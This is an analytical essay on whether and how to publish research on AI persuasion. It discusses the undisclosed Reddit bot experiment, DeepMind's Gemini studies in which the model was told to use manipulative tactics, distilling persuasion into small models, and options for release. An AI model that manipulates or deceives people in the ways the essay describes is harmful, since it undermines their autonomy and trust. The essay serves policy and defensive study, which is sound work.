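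The committee considered the results important and did not ask the researchers to withhold them. The moderators opposed publication because it might encourage similar experiments. The researchers replied that the findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation, but then decided not to publish.

By then the main result was public. Retraction Watch noted that a preliminary article was available, and iAfrica reported its finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The study measured persuasiveness by how often users marked a comment as having changed their view. This comparison is weaker than the one with debate champions, because nobody randomly assigned the human commenters or paid them to do their best.

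The protest was about consent, and refusing to publish is a reasonable penalty for collecting data without it. The refusal kept almost nothing from propagandists, who could learn from the news that the bots had worked and that nobody on the forum had raised the alarm. Other researchers lost more, because they could not examine a full account of the only large test on people who had not signed up for any study.

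### Google DeepMind's nine studies

By contrast, Google DeepMind published nine studies of its model Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. The studies, by Akbulut and colleagues, involved 10,101 people and covered public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India.

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Two-thirds then chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive or invent facts with the other half. The remaining third read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could back their opinion with money, for instance by giving up part of a bonus. At the end, they learned from a video and a compulsory quiz that the charities, investment funds and food supplements were all invented.

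The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side the model or the cards supported.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, the model clearly beat the cards, but telling it to manipulate people made no detectable difference to how many changed sides. In health, that instruction did make a difference, and the model without it did no better than the cards. Part of the reason the effect was larger in finance may be that a chat can explain an unfamiliar investment better than a card can.

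It was harder to change what people did with their money than to change their opinions. About 15% of people who had discussed a policy with the model donated, compared with 12% of those who had read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, the share who invested their bonus rose from 52% to about 61%.

The team also had another language model count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that disparaged another group tended to change more. An operator might find these results useful, but they are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

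DeepMind announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that it was releasing all the materials needed to run studies with the same method. It hoped to help other developers test their models and to protect the public. Akbulut and colleagues also aim to release the data. Results varied so much between subjects and countries that a test in one setting is a poor guide to another, which is a good reason to let other teams repeat the work. DeepMind also gains if other companies and regulators adopt its test.

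The results seem to justify the release. The instructions to manipulate are the most alarming part, but in politics they achieved little more than stating a goal alone did. The data need more care if they include full conversations matched to each person's change of opinion, since someone could use these to train a more persuasive model.

DeepMind's participants had agreed to take part in a study and were told the truth afterwards, while the Reddit users had not agreed to take part in one. This explains the different reactions to the two studies better than the danger of their findings does.

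### Company policies and official rules

In April 2025, the month of the Reddit protests, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows when testing powerful models. It said it would instead handle persuasion risks through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, and by investigating misuse. Known operations partly support this approach, because investigators caught the operators through their accounts, and a persuasion score would not have identified any of them. But an investigation usually starts after somebody has misused a model, whereas a company that tests a model before release can still delay or change it.

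DeepMind added such a test, which King describes as an "exploratory" threshold for harmful manipulation in the company's safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The word "exploratory" suggests that the company has not settled how to measure this.

The two companies' duties are more similar than their own frameworks suggest, because both have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, under which makers of the most capable models assess harmful manipulation. The code does not specify how much of a persuasion study they should publish.

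Official rules on dual-use research give persuasion researchers little guidance either. American policy concerns dangerous pathogens and toxins. The European Union's export controls on dual-use goods cover listed items and exempt basic research and information already in the public domain. The World Health Organization's framework mentions manipulation of how people think, but it is non-binding advice on the life sciences. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI practices if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, but it does not restrict papers about them.

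Under American federal rules, ethics committees are supposed to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings when they weigh its risks. A committee may therefore consider whether a chatbot will upset participants without discussing who might copy the chatbot.

### What researchers promise

Without rules, researchers decide for themselves what to say about misuse. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* withholds its prompts, and the AI Security Institute withholds nearly all its transcripts. Readers can verify both commitments by checking whether the material is available.

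Most precautions protect the participants. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 British adults, about 450 of whom talked aloud with a chatbot about feminism. When the researchers gave the chatbot a side to take, it shifted opinions towards that side. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the chatbot's instructions and warned them that it could be wrong. They also printed the instructions in an appendix. This revealed little about how to persuade people, since the instructions told the chatbot to keep to a position without telling it to persuade anyone.

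Researchers commit themselves to less when they list good uses for their work. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) describe software they built to identify which comments on r/ChangeMyView had changed somebody's mind. The best version was right about 83% of the time. The researchers suggest that it could help to detect influence campaigns, reduce misinformation and measure "the effectiveness of online narratives". A propaganda office would also be interested in measuring effectiveness, and could use the software to pick the most persuasive of several drafts.

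Technical papers can disclose more than trials do. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on about 1,700 successful attempts at persuasion by a larger one. In one setting, where the targets were other language models, the success rate of a model small enough for a cheap laptop rose from 51% to 95%, close to the larger model's 98%. When the levers team trained models to imitate successful conversations, it found no gain in persuading people. He, Liu and colleagues also published their prompts in an appendix.

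A useful statement would name what the researchers are withholding, who can ask for it, who decides and when they will reconsider. Expressing hope that nobody will misuse the work doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. OpenAI came close to such a statement in 2019, when it published the agreement its partners had to sign.

### Six options

When researchers publish everything, others can find their mistakes. Outsiders learned how much journals overstate the effects of nudges only because two American nudge units gave them access to all their trials. The objection is that nobody can take back a release, and that some materials, such as a trained model, can be used by people who could never have made them.

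**Publishing findings without prompts or trained models** tells regulators how large an effect is and what causes it, which is mostly what they need to know, and withholds the items that save an operator the most work. But withholding a prompt may hinder critics more than operators, because anyone can write a prompt that asks for facts and evidence, while critics need the exact wording to tell whether a test measured persuasion or mere obedience. Withholding a model hinders critics less.

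Giving access only to vetted researchers lets outsiders check sensitive material without releasing it to everyone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, so that researchers need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering. But vetted people can lose material or change employers. The myPersonality data was meant only for registered scholars, yet a working password for it ended up online. Vetting also tends to favour well-known universities.

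Delaying publication by a few months can make a large difference if a defence is on its way, as it does with software flaws. For example, Facebook was already planning to stop apps from collecting data about users' friends when SCL arrived. But the public will never become immune to persuasion, so waiting for that would mean never publishing. Leaks can also cut a delay short. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the model leaked 12 days after the company first let people use it online.

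**Review before the study begins** is the only one of the six that can improve the study itself. A reviewer could have told the Zurich team to recruit volunteers, or asked whether it needed to invent a trauma counsellor. Review also comes before researchers have spent years on a result they badly want to publish. The Zurich committee did raise concerns, but its advice was not binding. Most committees know more about consent forms than about influence operations, and companies and armed forces can avoid university committees.

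**Limits on data, funding or contracts.** Operators have often been short of data, staff and money, but they could buy the research in bookshops. These limits can therefore hinder them more than secrecy would. But broad limits also hurt people who mean no harm. A platform that shuts out data collectors also shuts out the academics who study propaganda on it, and a university that refuses all military money gives up work on detecting fake accounts. A government must also be willing to restrict its own agencies, which can usually give it reasons not to.

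### Testing the options on four earlier transfers

The table compares the options by whether they would have stopped or slowed the transfers to GCHQ, buyers of target audience analysis, Cambridge Analytica and GoLaxy.

| Option | GCHQ | Target audience analysis | Cambridge Analytica | GoLaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | No | No | No | No |
| Findings only | No, it used findings | No, it used general findings | Unlikely, the technique was in textbooks | No, it had its own researchers |
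| Vetted access | No, its psychologist would have qualified | No, the psychology was public | Slightly, a refusal made SCL collect new data | No, the researchers were insiders |
| Delay | No, most of the work was old | No, most of the work was old | Possibly | No |
| Prior review | Not of the studies, perhaps of the secondment | No, a private firm developed it | Possibly, if it covered academics' companies | Unlikely, the state would be reviewing itself |
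| Limits on data, funding or contracts | Yes, without a seconded psychologist | Yes, if governments had not paid for courses | Yes, if Facebook had acted a year sooner | Slightly, through platforms and foreign partners |

Cambridge Analytica is the best case for delaying publication. The paper on predicting personality from Facebook Likes appeared in 2013, and SCL approached the Cambridge academics within about a year. If the paper had come out in mid-2015, Kogan's app could no longer have collected data on users' friends. But a delay might also have left people's Likes visible to strangers for longer.

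The GCHQ column shows how little reviewers can foresee about the later use of research. Huffaker studied groups for quilters and breast cancer patients, so a review committee would have had little reason to object. A university or professional society could more sensibly have asked what a psychologist would do on secondment to an intelligence agency. GCHQ might then have hired somebody else, so limiting secondments would probably have slowed the transfer without stopping it.

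GoLaxy is the hardest case for every option, because the Chinese state owns the institute it came from and is a large customer for such products. Foreign universities and Western platforms have much more influence over it than any journal editor. Universities could decline joint projects, and platforms could keep making fake accounts difficult to run, which has already caused GoLaxy trouble.

Limits look most effective in the table partly because they are easy to design in hindsight. In early 2014, few people at Facebook were thinking about a psychologist with an old app, and Canada's defence department wanted the course it bought. The known cases are also mostly older, and the operators in them took ideas, training or personal data. A future operator might take a model trained to persuade, in which case withholding the model could matter more than the table suggests.

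### What one team should release

Suppose a university team pays 20,000 people £3 each to talk to a chatbot about political issues. It tests five sets of instructions and records how much each person's opinion changes. It then uses the conversations to train a second model that picks persuasive replies. The team must now decide what to publish.

The team should publish the average effects in full, including those of instructions that failed. Regulators need them, and an operator who learns that a method works poorly is no more dangerous than before. The team should also publish each participant's group and their opinion before and after, so that others can repeat the analysis. Before releasing these data, it should replace exact ages with age bands and delete anything participants wrote in their own words.

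Whether the team should publish its instructions depends on the results. If the best set beats "be as persuasive as possible" by half a point on the 100-point scale, the team should publish it, because critics need the wording and an operator would gain almost nothing from it. If it beats the plain request by 10 points, the team should describe the instructions only in general terms, because operators would struggle to find them on their own. It should also show the wording to a few outside experts and warn the companies whose models respond to it, since they may be able to train the models to refuse.

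The team should publish only a couple of dozen of the conversations, with participants' permission, so that readers can see what the chatbot did. Vetted researchers could study the rest on the team's own computers without downloading them, which removes the risk of someone passing on the file and its password. Scores for how far each person's views moved should also be restricted. Collecting a similar set would cost about £60,000 in participants' pay, which might deter a small consultancy.

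The reply-picking model should stay private, because people can use it without understanding how it works. An outside laboratory can check it. The team should test it once a year against the latest models that anyone can download. If those persuade just as well without it, there is little reason to keep it secret.

Software that fact-checks the chatbot should be public, since journalists and platforms can use it. The program that ran the chats can also be public, since it resembles what survey companies already sell. DeepMind's experimental platform, for example, is public.

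There is much less reason to withhold details of ordinary behaviour-change trials. If a hospital finds that a text message raises vaccination attendance by 2 percentage points, other hospitals need the exact words, the timing and the cost. An army could read them too, but it would learn little it could use on people who don't trust it. The hospital should also publish the messages that failed, so that other hospitals don't waste money on them.

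A few such trials need more thought. The Michigan researchers foresaw that campaigns would copy their letter about neighbours' voting, and campaigns did. Withholding the wording would not have helped much, because "we will tell your neighbours" is easy to rephrase. The researchers could have tested how many recipients felt threatened and published that next to the cost per vote, so that campaign managers would have seen the method's drawback as well as its benefit.

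Personal records are the clearest thing to withhold in any of these trials. Suppose a bank tests frightening messages about fraud and keeps a list of which customers rang at once. A fraudster already knows that fear makes people ring, but he would pay well for the list.
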